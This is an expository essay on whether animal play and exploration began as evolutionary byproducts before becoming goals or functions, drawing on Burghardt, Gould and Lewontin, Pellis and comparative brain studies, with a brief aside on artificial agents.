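# Play and exploration as byproducts that become goals, in intelligent animals and artificial agents

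## What it means for a behaviour to come before its goal

Many kinds of animals play. They chase, wrestle, push objects around and repeat stunts that bring them no food, mate or safety at the time. *Why the cat wags her tail*, by Tahar-Malaussena, describes three dolphins playing in Orlando. One blew a ring of bubbles, another blew a ring that merged with it into a larger hoop, and the third appeared to try to pass through.

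On the goal-first account, the purpose came before the behaviour. Either natural selection favoured the behaviour because it did something useful, such as training a skill, or the animal already wanted something and the behaviour was a way to get it. On the behaviour-first account, the behaviour began as a side effect of something else, and only later became useful or became something the animal wants to do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a behaviour-first example in which dolphins blow bubbles to trap fish, and so may keep blowing them when there are no fish around. The paper it cites is about beluga whales, so the dolphin example is better taken as an illustration than as a finding. Designers of artificial agents face a similar question about whether something a system does by accident in training can become something it pursues.

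### Play and exploration

For a long time nobody could say what counted as play. Bruner, Jolly and Sylva (1976), in *Play*, recall that the psychologist Harold Schlosberg concluded in 1947 that a thing so hard to define was scarcely a manageable topic for experiments. With a dog or a monkey people get by on resemblance, since it acts as they do when they play. That fails with a turtle. Gordon Burghardt, who came to the subject through reptiles, drew up criteria that do not rely on empathy. Burghardt (2010), in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, requires a behaviour to meet all five, each in at least one respect:

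1. The behaviour is not fully functional in the form or setting in which it occurs. Some part of it does nothing for the animal's current survival.
2. It is spontaneous, voluntary, intentional, pleasurable, rewarding, reinforcing or done for its own sake. Any one of these is enough.
3. It differs from the serious version in form or timing. The animal may leave off the ending, exaggerate, fumble, start at too young an age or pick an odd target.
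4. The animal repeats it during at least part of its development, in a similar form that is not rigidly fixed.
5. It starts when the animal is fed, healthy, free from serious stress and not taken up with foraging, mating or avoiding predators. Mild stress, including boredom, may encourage it.

A young Komodo dragon at the National Zoo in Washington shows how Burghardt's criteria for play apply to an unlikely animal. She grabbed old shoes, boxes and drinks cans and shook them as a dog shakes a slipper, without trying to eat them, and she had tugs-of-war with a keeper she favoured. It is hard to tell whether she enjoyed any of this, which is why Burghardt leaves pleasure out of his one-sentence summary of the criteria and requires instead that the animal start voluntarily.

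Exploration is behaviour that gathers information about an object, a place or the agent's own abilities. Researchers usually contrast it with play using two questions, "what is this?" for exploration and "what can I do with it?" for play. The psychologist Corinne Hutt built a toy for children aged three to five, a table with a lever that worked buzzers, bells and counters. Bruner and colleagues report that the children first explored what it could do and, once satisfied, often played with it. An observer can often see when children switch from exploring to playing, because they are intent, hard to distract and flat in expression while exploring, but cheerful and easily drawn away while playing.

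Animals do not always switch visibly between exploration and play. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, a paper on the origins of tool use, treats the two as intertwined: play contains bits of exploration, each turns easily into the other, and in both the activity itself is the reward. The paper also defines exploration as having a goal, seeking information. For exploration, this definition makes the idea that the goal comes before the behaviour look stronger than it may be, because an animal that wanders around a new cage gathers information whether or not it is seeking any.

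### Goals, functions and byproducts

A goal is an outcome or activity that an agent represents, values and varies its actions to reach. The variation in actions is the easiest of these for an observer to check. In the experiments of *Not Playing by the Rules*, preschool children at play took on needless effort, such as jumping for a target out of reach or searching a larger space than they had to. Four- and five-year-olds given a plain task in a matched setting did it efficiently, so they knew how to. Once children had chosen the option that took more effort, even three-year-olds pursued it efficiently, by jumping straight up or searching neighbouring places in order. This is good evidence that the play had a goal, which the child had made up.

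The definition includes activities because some play has no end point. *Seeking Balance in Motion* argues that the key purpose of free play in early childhood is to keep the play going, disputing the common view that such play has no purpose. Children who use a metal pot as a hat one minute and a drum the next, so that the game can continue, are varying their means to that goal.

A function is the effect on survival or reproduction for which selection favoured a trait, and the animal need not know of it or want it. A byproduct is a trait that exists because it comes with another trait, not because selection favoured it for itself. Biologists also call it a spandrel, a word that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed in 1979 from architecture, where it means the space left over where arches meet. An exaptation is a trait that arose for another reason, or for none, and that organisms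 later put to use. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between* cites Leca and Gunst's argument that the flexibility of object play makes it well suited as an exaptation for tool use. An animal that keeps combining objects for no reward widens its repertoire, and some of the combinations may later serve as tools. A byproduct can also become an exaptation, and if selection then favours it for the new use, it gains a function.

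Suppose that stalking play evolved because kittens that practised grew into better hunters. A kitten stalking a ball need not be trying to become a better hunter. It may want the ball, or just the chase, and selection could favour kittens that like chasing even if they have no idea of adult life. So "because it's fun" and "because it trains hunting" can both explain why the same kitten plays. Play can be of no use to a kitten now and still have evolved because it made earlier kittens better hunters as adults. The immediate uselessness and remote usefulness of play are therefore compatible, although *Human Consciousness* calls them a contradiction, probably the central one in the whole discussion.

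The idea that play is practice for hunting is shaky. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites a 1980 study by T. M. Caro in which kittens raised with and without toys hunted equally well as adults. But even if the idea were wrong, the kitten would want the ball just as much.

### Four questions about the same behaviour

Someone who asks why a kitten plays may be asking any of four things:

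- Why did the behaviour first evolve?
- Does selection maintain it now?
- What moves the animal at this moment?
- How did this individual come to want to do it?

The list is close to one that the ethologist Niko Tinbergen drew up in 1963 for studying behaviour in general. Writers on play often answer one of the four questions and think they have answered another.

A behaviour's origin is easy to confuse with its present use, and Pellis, Burghardt and colleagues separate the two in *Modeling play*. In *How Play Makes for a More Adaptable Brain*, Pellis, Pellis and Himmler (2014) argue that certain conditions, including surplus resources and the way behaviour systems develop, make play-like behaviour possible, and that further conditions exaggerate it into patterns that animals can then co-opt. In rats and some primates, rough-and-tumble play among juveniles improves social competence and emotional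 control later in life, but not all species that play appear to gain this. If play evolved this way, it could have had no function at first and acquired one in rats, while having none today in another species that plays just as much.

The mechanism of a behaviour is what moves the animal at the moment, such as the twitch of a string, boredom, or whatever in the brain makes chasing rewarding. Pellis and Pellis describe work on the mechanisms of play and work on its functions as divergent fields that researchers have only recently begun to integrate. Inconsistent terminology has made this harder. Many biologists use "proximate" to refer to the mechanism, but *Are These Cats Playing?* uses "proximate functions" to refer to the immediate benefits of play to the animal.

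How an individual came to want something is a question about its own history. Bruner and colleagues retell an observation by Wolfgang Köhler, whose chimpanzees were learning to stack boxes to reach fruit hung high in their cages. As they got close to the solution, they often lost interest in eating the fruit. Stacking may have begun as a means of getting fruit and become a goal in itself. The psychologist Gordon Allport used the term functional autonomy for a motive that becomes independent of its source in this way. The chimpanzees may also have been less hungry by then, or tired. Facts about their ancestors would not settle which explanation is right.

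The behaviour-first account therefore contains two claims. The first is that, over evolution, the behaviour existed before it had a function. The second is that, within its own lifetime, the animal performed the behaviour before it wanted to. Either can be true without the other, because whether selection favoured a behaviour is independent of whether the animal pursues it.

| | The animal pursues it as a goal | The animal does not pursue it as a goal |
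|---|---|---|
| **Selected for its own effects** | A kitten stalking a ball, if such play evolved as hunting practice | A macaque copying a playmate's open-mouthed "play face" without intending to |
| **Byproduct of something else** | A dolphin blowing bubble rings for their own sake, if ring-blowing is left over from fishing | A moth circling a lamp, as a side effect of the way it orients by light |

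*Playing it cool* (Wright, Mayhew and colleagues, 2018), the source of the macaque example, describes rapid copying of this kind as an unconscious motor response that appears to lengthen play in the more tolerant macaque species. It is plausible, but not shown, that selection favoured the copying for this effect. The two conditional entries are harder to classify. The kitten and the dolphin look alike to an observer, since both play eagerly and come back for more. An animal's eagerness to play is evidence about whether it has a goal, but almost no evidence about whether selection favoured the behaviour. A behaviour can also move within the table, from byproduct to selected over many generations, or from unpursued to pursued within a few weeks of one animal's life.

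### Why "not fully functional" does not settle it

Burghardt's first criterion, that play does not do a full job for survival, applies only to the form and setting in which the behaviour occurs. Play could still bring partial benefits now and large ones later, so the criterion does not rule out selection for those benefits or establish the behaviour-first account. Karl Groos, whose 1898 book made practice the standard explanation of animal play, could easily have accepted the criterion, since he thought young animals were perfecting instincts they would need as adults.

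Burghardt (2011), in *Defining and Recognizing Play*, places instances of play on a continuum from the seemingly atavistic to the developmentally essential. He argues that infants learning to walk meet all five criteria for play, and that this is among the kinds of play that may be crucial for reaching a developmental milestone. Doodling can also count as play, though it may have no use. He allows that play as a whole may have no single function "or even, perhaps, any function at all". He leaves it to empirical research to find where a given instance falls on the continuum, since the label "play" does not settle this.

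Some definitions of play are unsuitable here because they already settle whether the behaviour or its goal came first. Robert Fagen defined play as behaviour that "functions to develop, practice, or maintain" abilities and social relationships. Wright and colleagues adopt his wording alongside Burghardt's criteria, which is reasonable for scoring videos of young macaques. Taken strictly, though, Fagen's wording means that a pure byproduct could never be play, which makes the goal-first account true by definition.

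The fifth criterion has a milder form of the same problem. According to Burghardt's surplus resource theory, play first appears when animals have spare energy, time and safety. But under this criterion, behaviour counts as play only if the animal is fed and unstressed, so finding play only in such animals is weak support for the theory. Better evidence would be, for instance, a rise in play when the same animals get more food.

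### What each account predicts

If play began as a byproduct, it should appear wherever conditions allow, even in species that don't benefit from it. It should use movements the species already has. Rearing an animal without play should often do no lasting harm, and where play does bring benefits, they should differ between lineages, because a use for play would have evolved separately in each. If selection instead favoured play from the start for a particular effect, animals deprived of play should do worse in that respect, and those that play a lot should do better. Play should also be concentrated at the ages and on the skills that benefit from it.

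The drawbacks of play are harder to interpret. Tahar-Malaussena cites Robert Harcourt's observations of seals, in which 22 of the 26 pups that died had been attacked by sea lions while playing. These figures can't be turned into a measure of risk without knowing how much of their time pups spend playing. *Human Consciousness* argues that an activity which uses so much energy could not be so widespread without some important gain. That would follow if selection could remove play without changing anything else. But if play comes with a valuable trait, such as a general readiness to move and investigate, the benefit of that trait can outweigh the drawbacks of both. A defender of the byproduct account then has to say what that trait is and why selection has not separated the two.

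The two accounts predict different orders of events within an animal's lifetime. On the behaviour-first account, an animal performs the act before it shows any sign of seeking it. The seeking then grows with experience and may outlast whatever reward first came with the act. On the goal-first account, even an inexperienced animal should look for the opportunity, work to get it, and try another way when the first is blocked. Distinguishing the accounts requires observing the animal from the beginning, because footage of practised adults is consistent with both.

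Experiments that deprive animals of play can test what play does now, but not how it began. If rats reared without play grow up socially inept, that is evidence that play benefits rats now, and selection may therefore be maintaining it. But a behaviour-first theorist, who thinks play began as a byproduct and acquired its uses later, would expect the same result. To investigate the origin, researchers have to compare species and see whether play without measurable benefit appears near the base of the family tree, with the useful kinds on later branches.

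## How play could evolve as a side effect

Biologists often explain a trait by what it is good for. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) argued that this can get the order of events backwards. Their first example was St Mark's in Venice, whose central dome stands on rounded arches. Each of the four tapering spaces between the arches, called spandrels, holds a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water, who represents a biblical river. A builder who puts a dome on rounded arches gets spandrels whether or not anyone wants to decorate them, but the figures fit so well that a visitor might think the spaces were made to hold them.

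"Panglossian" refers to Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who thought that noses existed to carry spectacles. Gould and Lewontin agreed with Darwin that selection is the most important cause of evolutionary change, but they objected that biologists accepted claims about particular adaptations on too little evidence. They said their colleagues split an animal into separate traits, thought of a use for each, and thought of another when the first one failed.

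One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was D. P. Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. At two nests, Barash placed a stuffed male nearby while the resident male was away, once before the female laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The returning males attacked the dummy and their own mates the first time, but much less later. Barash concluded that males guard against being cuckolded while there is still a risk of it. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might simply have learned that the bird was a dummy. Barash could have tested this by showing it to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid. Another team repeated the study with eastern bluebirds and found no such behaviour. They suggested that mates were harder to replace in that species, so both results still fitted the theory.

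Anyone who calls a trait an adaptation has to say what result would count against the claim, and test it against explanations that involve no adaptation. Some claims can be checked. Herbert Spencer, for example, reasoned that the ridges on fingertips protect the mouths of sweat glands lying between them. Francis Galton refuted this by pointing out that the glands open along the tops of the ridges.

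A trait's current use may not be the reason it evolved. *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs to help it stand up, but its ancestors had longer ones, so this use doesn't explain why they shrank. The front legs may have shrunk because the head and hind legs grew. Similarly, play may exercise a kitten's muscles even if it didn't evolve for that purpose.

A claim that play is a byproduct needs the same kind of evidence as a claim that it evolved for its uses, since a story about side effects is just as easy to make up. Gould and Lewontin cite a good example, Adolf Seilacher's work on a pattern of diverging lines that is common across the molluscs and appears in ridges, colours and minerals inside the shell. The coloured version can do nothing for many of the clams that have it, because they live buried in sediment or have an outer layer thick enough to hide it. In one species that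 lives on the branches of hydrozoans, the pattern works as mimicry and varies much less. A similar test for play would check whether it takes a more definite form in species that benefit from it than in species that don't. The result might be hard to interpret, because variation may be what makes some kinds of play useful.

### What play could be a byproduct of

Play could be a byproduct of at least four things, one of which is general intelligence. An animal that solves problems by investigating and trying things out may keep doing so when it has no problem to solve, particularly if it gets bored. If so, play should be more common or more complex in more intelligent species. Researchers have tried to test this by comparing brain sizes.

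Play could also be a side effect of surplus energy and time. Spencer suggested in 1855 that animals play to work off energy they don't need for survival. If so, an animal should play more when food is plentiful than when it is scarce, however intelligent it is. Studying clever but hungry animals could help show whether play depends on surplus energy or on intelligence.

Play could also come from motor systems that are not yet mature. Pellis and colleagues, in *How Play Makes for a More Adaptable Brain*, point out that a behaviour develops piecemeal, and that parts of it can appear before the animal can regulate them. When young rats play-fight, they compete to nuzzle the nape of each other's neck, while young Djungarian hamsters compete to lick and nuzzle each other's mouth. Adults of each species do the same before mating. In serious fights, both species try to bite the rump and lower flanks.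 Their play fighting therefore looks much more like early, unfinished sexual behaviour than like practice for combat. Gorillas, however, target the edge of the shoulder in both play and serious fights.

The last candidate is a foraging or fighting routine that runs without its usual target. Burghardt describes a large saltwater crocodile that repeatedly chased and attacked a ball that a keeper was pulling on a rope outside the enclosure. The crocodile was past the age of half-formed movements, and it need not have been especially clever. If an animal's threshold for attacking is low enough, a moving ball may be sufficient to trigger an attack. Such routines may contribute more to play in some animals than in others. Pellis and colleagues cite evidence that play is more closely tied to the motivation to hunt in cats than in dogs, whose play is more strongly influenced by social factors.

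These sources of play can combine. A young rat in a safe nest has food, time and a half-developed repertoire of mating behaviour, and any of these might lead it to play. Fragments of immature behaviour should disappear as the animal matures, but an adult can still have spare energy or a low threshold for attack. According to Pellis and colleagues, adults play in half or more of primate species. Immaturity alone can't explain that, although adults might have kept a habit that began in the young.

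### Surplus resource theory

Burghardt's surplus resource theory combines several of these sources and adds an account of what may happen next. He came to it by asking why reptiles play so little. He notes that reptiles get little or no help from their parents, so they have to find food and avoid danger by themselves from the start. Their metabolic rate averages about a tenth of a typical mammal's, and their bodies are generally not suited to prolonged vigorous activity. They also have a smaller range of limb and facial movements to use in play.

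In the theory, energy is only one of the resources an animal needs for play. It also needs good health, enough time, a rich stock of instinctive movements, and safety, which parents often provide. Its surroundings matter too, including the weather, predators and the number of possible playmates. A well-fed lizard might have energy to spare but lack most of the other resources.

When enough of these conditions are present, animals may start doing things they don't need to do to survive. Burghardt calls this primary-process play, and it is the byproduct stage of the theory. It can grow out of boredom, low thresholds for behaviour, immature movements or excess metabolic energy, and it doesn't have to have any long-term effects, good or bad.

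Secondary-process play helps keep the animal in condition. Running about maintains the heart and keeps the body flexible, and Burghardt suggests that mental games may slow the effects of dementia in people. Tertiary-process play includes play that may be crucial for acquiring a social, physical or mental skill, such as infants' learning to walk.

Burghardt distinguishes three processes of play by their role in an animal's life, and he thinks all three can occur together in humans. He also uses this scheme to propose that selection may have turned play that at first had no adaptive consequences into play that served development and reproduction.

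In his foreword to *The Genesis of Animal Play* (2006), Burghardt's main statement of the theory, Brian Sutton-Smith adds that play creates surplus resources as well as arising from them. An animal that learns a new movement in play can use it in later play, and perhaps to find more food. This loop could help explain why otters' play is unmistakable, while Burghardt recognised play in some turtles only after speeding up his film of them.

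Studies showing that hungry animals play less are better evidence for the theory than finding a surplus in animals that are already playing. But they don't show that play began as a byproduct. If play evolved to train animals for adulthood, hungry animals should still play less, because they have to survive the food shortage to benefit from the training.

### Where a function could come in

Pellis and colleagues have made the clearest attempt to trace how a byproduct becomes useful. They propose four stages by which early sexual behaviour in rodents could have turned into play fighting.

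| Stage | What the young animals do | What it does for them |
|---|---|---|
| **Incipient play** | They show fragments of mating behaviour before maturity | Nothing |
| **Rudimentary play fighting** | They show the same fragments often and reliably, with little change from the adult form | Normal adult mating comes to depend on the experience |
| **True play fighting** | They elaborate some of the movements, so that play and mating look clearly different | They acquire the sexual skills they will need |
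| **Emancipated play fighting** | They exaggerate the pattern further and use it in new settings, even as adults | It serves social purposes as well as sexual ones |

Incipient play corresponds to Burghardt's primary process, rudimentary play fighting roughly to his secondary process, and true play fighting to his tertiary process. Pellis and colleagues added emancipated play fighting because adult rats use play to assess and manipulate one another. They concede that the difference between a fourth process and an advanced form of the tertiary one may be merely semantic.

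The most interesting step is the one from incipient to rudimentary play. If almost every young animal in a population shows these fragments of mating behaviour, the experience is a reliable part of growing up, and brain development can come to use it in place of a process that used to run without experience. The young animals needn't do anything new, and as adults they needn't mate any better than their ancestors did. But they would mate worse if an experimenter had prevented them from playing when young. Depriving animals of play can therefore harm them even if play has never improved anything.

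Selection for better play begins with true play fighting. If young animals get most of the useful experience while wrestling, those whose tactics lead to more wrestling will do better as adults. Over generations, play will come to include more wrestling, and it will then have a function in the strict sense.

The rodent family tree supports part of this story. Pellis and colleagues mapped the complexity of play fighting onto a tree of the murid rodents, which include rats, mice, gerbils and hamsters, and looked for the history that required the fewest changes. In that history, the common ancestor already had moderately complex play, which became more complex in some descendants and became simpler or almost disappeared in others. This is good evidence that play changes in different directions in different lineages.

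Comparing living species gives weaker evidence about how play began. A species with simple play may have lost a more complex form, so we can't assume that it plays as the first players did. Pellis and colleagues accept this and present the stages as a conceptual order, not the actual course of evolution. Wider comparisons suggest that the ancestor of all rodents played in a rudimentary way or not at all, but they don't show whether such play was useless.

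### Modelling the origin of play

Between 2011 and 2013, NIMBioS, an American institute for mathematical biology, brought together a working group on the evolution of play. The group's papers appeared in a special issue in 2015. *Modeling play*, by Pellis and colleagues, is a conceptual argument about what models should explain, and its summary reports no simulation. Because play is rare and scattered across the animal kingdom, Pellis and colleagues infer that it arose many times, perhaps without a function at first, and that different lineages then changed it in different ways. On this view, a model of how play began does not explain its present use, and modellers should not expect to find a single "adaptive value of play".

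Burghardt's survey found play in only five of about thirty phyla, the major groups into which zoologists divide animals by body plan, and those five are only distantly related. This is strong evidence that play evolved separately many times, but much weaker evidence that it was useless at first. A behaviour that is useful only in unusual circumstances would also be rare, and would also evolve separately wherever those circumstances arose.

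*To play or not to play?* (2015) uses a simulation to test whether useless play could spread. The simulated animals reproduce once, without sex. They forage when their energy is below a threshold and rest when it is above. Foraging success depends on their skill and on how much food is left, which runs down over each generation and is replenished for the next. A mutation makes some animals play for part of the time they would otherwise spend resting. Playing uses more energy than resting and carries a higher risk of death, and in the basic version it brings no direct benefit.

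The play mutation nevertheless took over the population when food was abundant. The animals ended up playing only about a tenth of the time when they weren't hungry. Players burned energy, got hungry sooner and went back to foraging earlier, which left less food for the animals that had been resting. The paper calls this spiteful behaviour because players harm themselves but may harm others more.

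In another version of the model, play improved foraging. It spread faster, and animals spent more and more time on it, until they used up the food so quickly that the population of players collapsed and play vanished. So in this model useful play was harder to maintain than useless play, though the result depends heavily on a food supply that animals can exhaust.

The simulation shows that play can spread without training any skill, but not quite that it can spread as a byproduct. Players outcompete non-players because playing sends them back to the food early, and selection favours the play mutation for that effect. Gould and Lewontin describe a similar case, in which selection favours a mutation that doubles the number of eggs, and it spreads through the population even though the extra young all starve and the animals are no better adapted.

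The paper acknowledges that any other way of wasting energy would have served the simulated animals as well as play. The players also compete only with animals that rest when full. A mutant that kept foraging even when full might beat both, but the model doesn't include one.

### When selection opposes play but play still increases

A calculation with invented numbers can illustrate a byproduct in the stricter sense. Quantitative geneticists use the multivariate breeder's equation to predict how the averages of several traits will change over one generation:

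Δz = Gβ

Δz is the change in each trait. β is the direct selection on each trait, meaning how strongly that trait affects reproductive success if the others stay the same. G is a table of genetic variances, which measure how much heritable variation there is in each trait, and covariances, which measure how far the genes that increase one trait also increase another.

Suppose that intelligence and playfulness each have a genetic variance of 1, and that their covariance is 0.5. Selection favours intelligence with a strength of +0.3 and opposes play with a strength of −0.1. The changes are then:

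- Intelligence: (1 × 0.3) + (0.5 × −0.1) = 0.25
- Play: (0.5 × 0.3) + (1 × −0.1) = 0.05

Play increases even though, among equally intelligent animals, those that play less leave more offspring. Selection for intelligence raises play by 0.15, while selection against play lowers it by only 0.1. Play will rise as long as the selection against it is weaker than 0.15. The link between play and intelligence also slightly limits the increase in intelligence, which would have risen by 0.3 without it.

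Breeding experiments have produced indirect changes of this kind. Gould and Lewontin report Russell Lande's analysis of mice selected for body size alone. Brain size changed too, with a slope of 0.35, so a doubling of body size would come with a brain about 27% larger.

Domestic rats may be an example of play increasing as a side effect. Pellis and colleagues note that domestic rats are more playful than wild ones and wrestle more, while domestic mice play much as wild mice do. If breeders weren't choosing rats for playfulness, it may have increased as a result of tameness or a longer youth. Ample food and safety in captivity could also have made the rats more playful, but captive mice have those too.

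But the link between intelligence and play may change. Genetic variants that increase intelligence without increasing play will do better than variants that increase both, and as the first kind spreads, the covariance between the two traits should fall. In the example, play stops rising when the covariance drops to one third. At 0.2, play would fall by 0.04 per generation.

Play would eventually decline even if the covariance stayed at 0.5. Selection for more intelligence stops once the harm to fitness from a better brain equals the benefit. Only the selection against play is then left, and play falls by 0.1 in the next generation. Intelligence falls with it by 0.05, which brings back some selection for intelligence, but only enough to slow the decline of play. The two traits stop changing when neither is under direct selection, and for a behaviour that only reduces fitness, this means no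 play at all. A covariance of 1 is the exception in this example, because then neither trait can change without the other.

A harmful byproduct can therefore be common for a while, but to last it has to do very little harm, be tightly constrained or be useful. According to Gould and Lewontin's discussion of random changes in gene frequency, harmful variants often become established by chance if their disadvantage is no larger than about one divided by the size of the population. In a population of 1,000, selection could easily fail to remove a habit of chasing leaves that reduced an animal's reproductive success by less than a tenth of a per cent. More harmful play would need another explanation.

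Gould and Lewontin put more weight on constraint. They rejected the assumption that "selection can break any correlation", and thought early development especially hard to change because early errors accumulate and disrupt what comes later. Fragments of adult behaviour in young animals might be hard to remove for this reason. But play fighting seems easier to remove, since several rodent lineages have lost it or nearly lost it and survived. Where rodents still play a great deal, the play is therefore more likely to be useful, or to do little harm, than to be impossible to remove. If it has become useful, selection now favours it instead of opposing it, and play would keep increasing even if its link with intelligence disappeared.

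## Whether intelligence is what produces play

That calculation was based on the assumption that intelligence and play share genes. Researchers have looked for a real link mainly by comparing brains, which are easier to measure across species than intelligence.

Brain size is a rough measure of intelligence. University of Michigan's *Brain power in animals* describes an experiment in which animals of many species tried to solve a puzzle, and 35 per cent succeeded. Species with large brains for their body size did better. Bears succeeded 70 per cent of the time, while meerkats and mongooses did worst. But Magielse, Heuer and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* that the order of capuchin monkeys and gorillas reverses when they are ranked by cognitive ability instead of relative brain size. The number of neurons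 may matter more than brain volume, and the same increase in brain size adds fewer neurons in rodents than in primates.

### Brain size across mammals

If a dozen species of macaque all have large brains and all play, they may have inherited both traits from one ancestor, so they don't count as separate pieces of evidence. Iwaniuk, Nelson and Pellis (2001), in *Do big-brained animals play more?*, dealt with this by using independent contrasts, a method that compares branches of the family tree instead of species. At each fork, the researcher measures how much the two branches differ in brain size and in play. Across 15 orders of mammals (large groups such as the rodents or the primates), the larger-brained branch was usually the more playful one.

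Within orders, Iwaniuk and colleagues found no significant relationship between brain size and play among rodents or primates, and inconsistent results among marsupials. If large brains made animals play, larger-brained rodents should generally play more than smaller-brained ones. Brain size varies less within an order than between orders, so the study could easily have missed a weak effect, but it should have detected a strong one.

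Orders also differ in many ways besides brain size. In *Evolving a Playful Brain*, Pellis and Iwaniuk (2004) suggest that large increases in brain size may have come with many other traits, and that play could be a byproduct of one of them. Under Burghardt's surplus resource theory, long parental care would be a candidate.

Another possibility is that "play" covers too many behaviors to have one cause. Pellis and Iwaniuk scored rodent species from one to three on play fighting, based on how much they wrestle, and on locomotor play, which means running, turning and twisting. Species that scored high on one tended to score low on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.54 across species, and between −0.30 and −0.44 after accounting for how closely the species are related. If intelligence created a general readiness to play, both kinds should have increased together.

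House mice have larger brains for their size than rats, but they learn new tasks more slowly and reach a lower level of skill. Both species get the top score for locomotor play, but mice hardly play-fight. This difference gives some support to the idea that intelligence produces play, since rats are the better learners, but we would have expected the opposite from relative brain size.

### Parts of the primate brain

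Studies of particular brain regions have given clearer results than studies of total brain size. Lewis and Barton (2006), in *Amygdala size and hypothalamus size predict social play frequency in nonhuman primates*, found that primates with a relatively large amygdala and hypothalamus play together more, even after controlling for the size of other structures, but found no such relationship for nonsocial play. The amygdala helps an animal judge threats, and Lewis and Barton connect their result with skills such as assessing others and reading their faces, which are a kind of intelligence but have little to do with solving puzzles.

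Results conflict on whether play is linked to the relative size of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, which is especially large in primates. *The relationship between play, brain growth and behavioural flexibility in primates* (Montgomery, 2014) cites a link between social play and the relative size of both the neocortex and the cerebellum. But *Brain system size and adult–adult play in primates* (Pellis and Iwaniuk, 2002) reports that the relative size of the neocortex doesn't predict how common play is in marsupials or primates. The 2002 paper focused on play between adults, so the two results may not be about the same behaviour.

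Montgomery also found that, across 11 primate species, play was more common in those that more often used tools, extracted hidden food, invented new behaviours and deceived one another. *The coevolution of play and the cortico-cerebellar system in primates* (Kerney, Smaers and colleagues, 2017) cites this as support for the idea that play trains such abilities. The finding is the most direct evidence that cleverer primates play more, but it fits equally well with the idea that cleverness causes play.

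Kerney and colleagues studied a network that links the association areas of the cortex, including the prefrontal cortex, with the posterior part of the cerebellum. On their account, the association areas build mental models of the world, the prefrontal cortex controls these models in line with the animal's goals, and the cerebellum learns sequences of thought and action so that the animal can carry them out smoothly. They found data for eight primate species on both this network and the share of time spent playing, averaged over ages and sexes. For each part of the brain, they calculated how much larger or smaller it was than expected from the size of a suitable comparison structure. They then tested how well this difference predicted play, using a regression that allows for relatedness between species. R² is the proportion of the variation in play that a part's relative size accounts for.

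| Part of the brain | R² | P, adjusted for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal grey matter | 0.743 | 0.022 |
| Grey matter of other association areas | 0.717 | 0.023 |
| Posterior cerebellum | 0.835 | 0.012 |
| Prefrontal grey matter and posterior cerebellum | 0.886 | 0.012 |
| Other association areas and posterior cerebellum | 0.930 | 0.012 |
| Primary visual cortex (control) | 0.035 | 0.801 |
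| Medial anterior cerebellum (control) | 0.003 | 0.902 |

The control structures deal mainly with vision, basic movement and bodily regulation. A link between these structures and play would have suggested that playful species just have larger brains overall.

An R² of 0.930 is remarkably high for animal behaviour, but it comes from only eight species. By the usual approximation for a correlation, an R² of 0.743 from eight points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.95. The figure of 0.035 for the visual cortex is compatible with a true value as high as about 0.6, so the visual cortex could still be linked to play. The five high figures are not separate findings, because the combined measures reuse the single ones and the parts of this network tend to expand together in evolution.

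The play data are also rough, because they come from studies that defined play differently and observed different numbers of animals, some captive and some wild. A species studied mainly in well-fed zoo animals could look more playful than it is.

As a further check, Kerney and colleagues used another team's scores for how often adults play together in 12 species. Where such play was common, prefrontal grey matter was 1.5 to 9 times as large as predicted for species with no recorded adult play. The other association areas also differed, but the posterior cerebellum, the best single predictor in the eight species, did not. The researchers suggest this measure of play may have been too narrow.

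### What the correlation could mean

If the correlation in primates is real, one explanation is that play helps to build the brain. Play fighting in young rats changes the anatomy and physiology of the prefrontal cortex, according to *Play partner preferences among groups of unfamiliar juvenile male rats*, which mentions similar findings in two other rodents. An individual's play can't enlarge the brain that its species inherits, so the evolutionary version must be that selection favoured more play in species with more brain to train. Kerney and colleagues favour this goal-first explanation.

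The brain network might instead produce play, as it would if play were a side effect of intelligence. Primates with a large prefrontal cortex and cerebellum would then play more because they are better at inventing and combining actions.

A long childhood could also drive both intelligence and play. Pellis and Iwaniuk note that larger-brained primates have longer juvenile phases. Their earlier paper, *Comparative analyses of the role of postnatal development*, reported that rodents with more complex play fighting are less mature at birth, and that adults play-fight more in primate species whose brains do more of their growing after birth. The Conversation's *Primates at play show why monkeying around is good for the brain* reports a similar result from 2014, apparently Montgomery's, for the time that primates spend playing. Childhood could also matter because of how play was measured. Kerney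 and colleagues averaged play over all ages, so a species with a long childhood could score high because more of the animals in the average were young.

Kerney and colleagues think it unlikely that the network produces play, because animals can play extensively without a cortex. They consider a shared cause in ecology or life history more plausible, and accept that their data can't rule it out.

### Rats without a cortex

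Evidence that animals can play without a cortex comes from rats. In *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats* (1994), Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues removed the cortex from newborn rats and tested their play as juveniles. The rats' play looked essentially normal. They invited others to play as much as intact rats did, and a platform that recorded movement showed no difference in vigour. But when two rats without a cortex played together, they pinned each other on their backs about half as often, and for less time. Panksepp and colleagues found no difference in the number of pins when they paired these rats with intact ones.

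In a more detailed analysis from 1992, which Pellis and Iwaniuk summarise, these rats still attacked each other's napes, and the attacks became more frequent in the juvenile period and then less frequent, at the usual ages. Like intact rats, they defended themselves against 80 to 90 per cent of attacks, dodged in 20 to 30 per cent, and took turns at having the advantage.

The rats without a cortex lost the ability to adjust their play. An intact juvenile often responds to an attack by rolling fully onto its back, whereas an adult male more often turns only its front half and keeps at least one hind foot on the ground. Rats without a cortex used this half-turn at the adult rate throughout their lives. Intact subordinate males also typically roll over for the dominant male but use the half-turn with other subordinates, whereas subordinates without a cortex failed to adapt their play to their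 partner.

These rats may have pinned each other less partly because they rolled over fully less often, and a pin needs one rat on its back. Panksepp and colleagues suggest that changes in movement and a weaker sense of touch reduced pinning. Their other experiments support the role of touch. Damage to the parietal cortex, which processes touch, reduced pinning by 65 per cent, and when they also numbed the skin on the upper backs of the rats with this damage, pinning stopped altogether. Damage to the frontal cortex did not reduce pinning.

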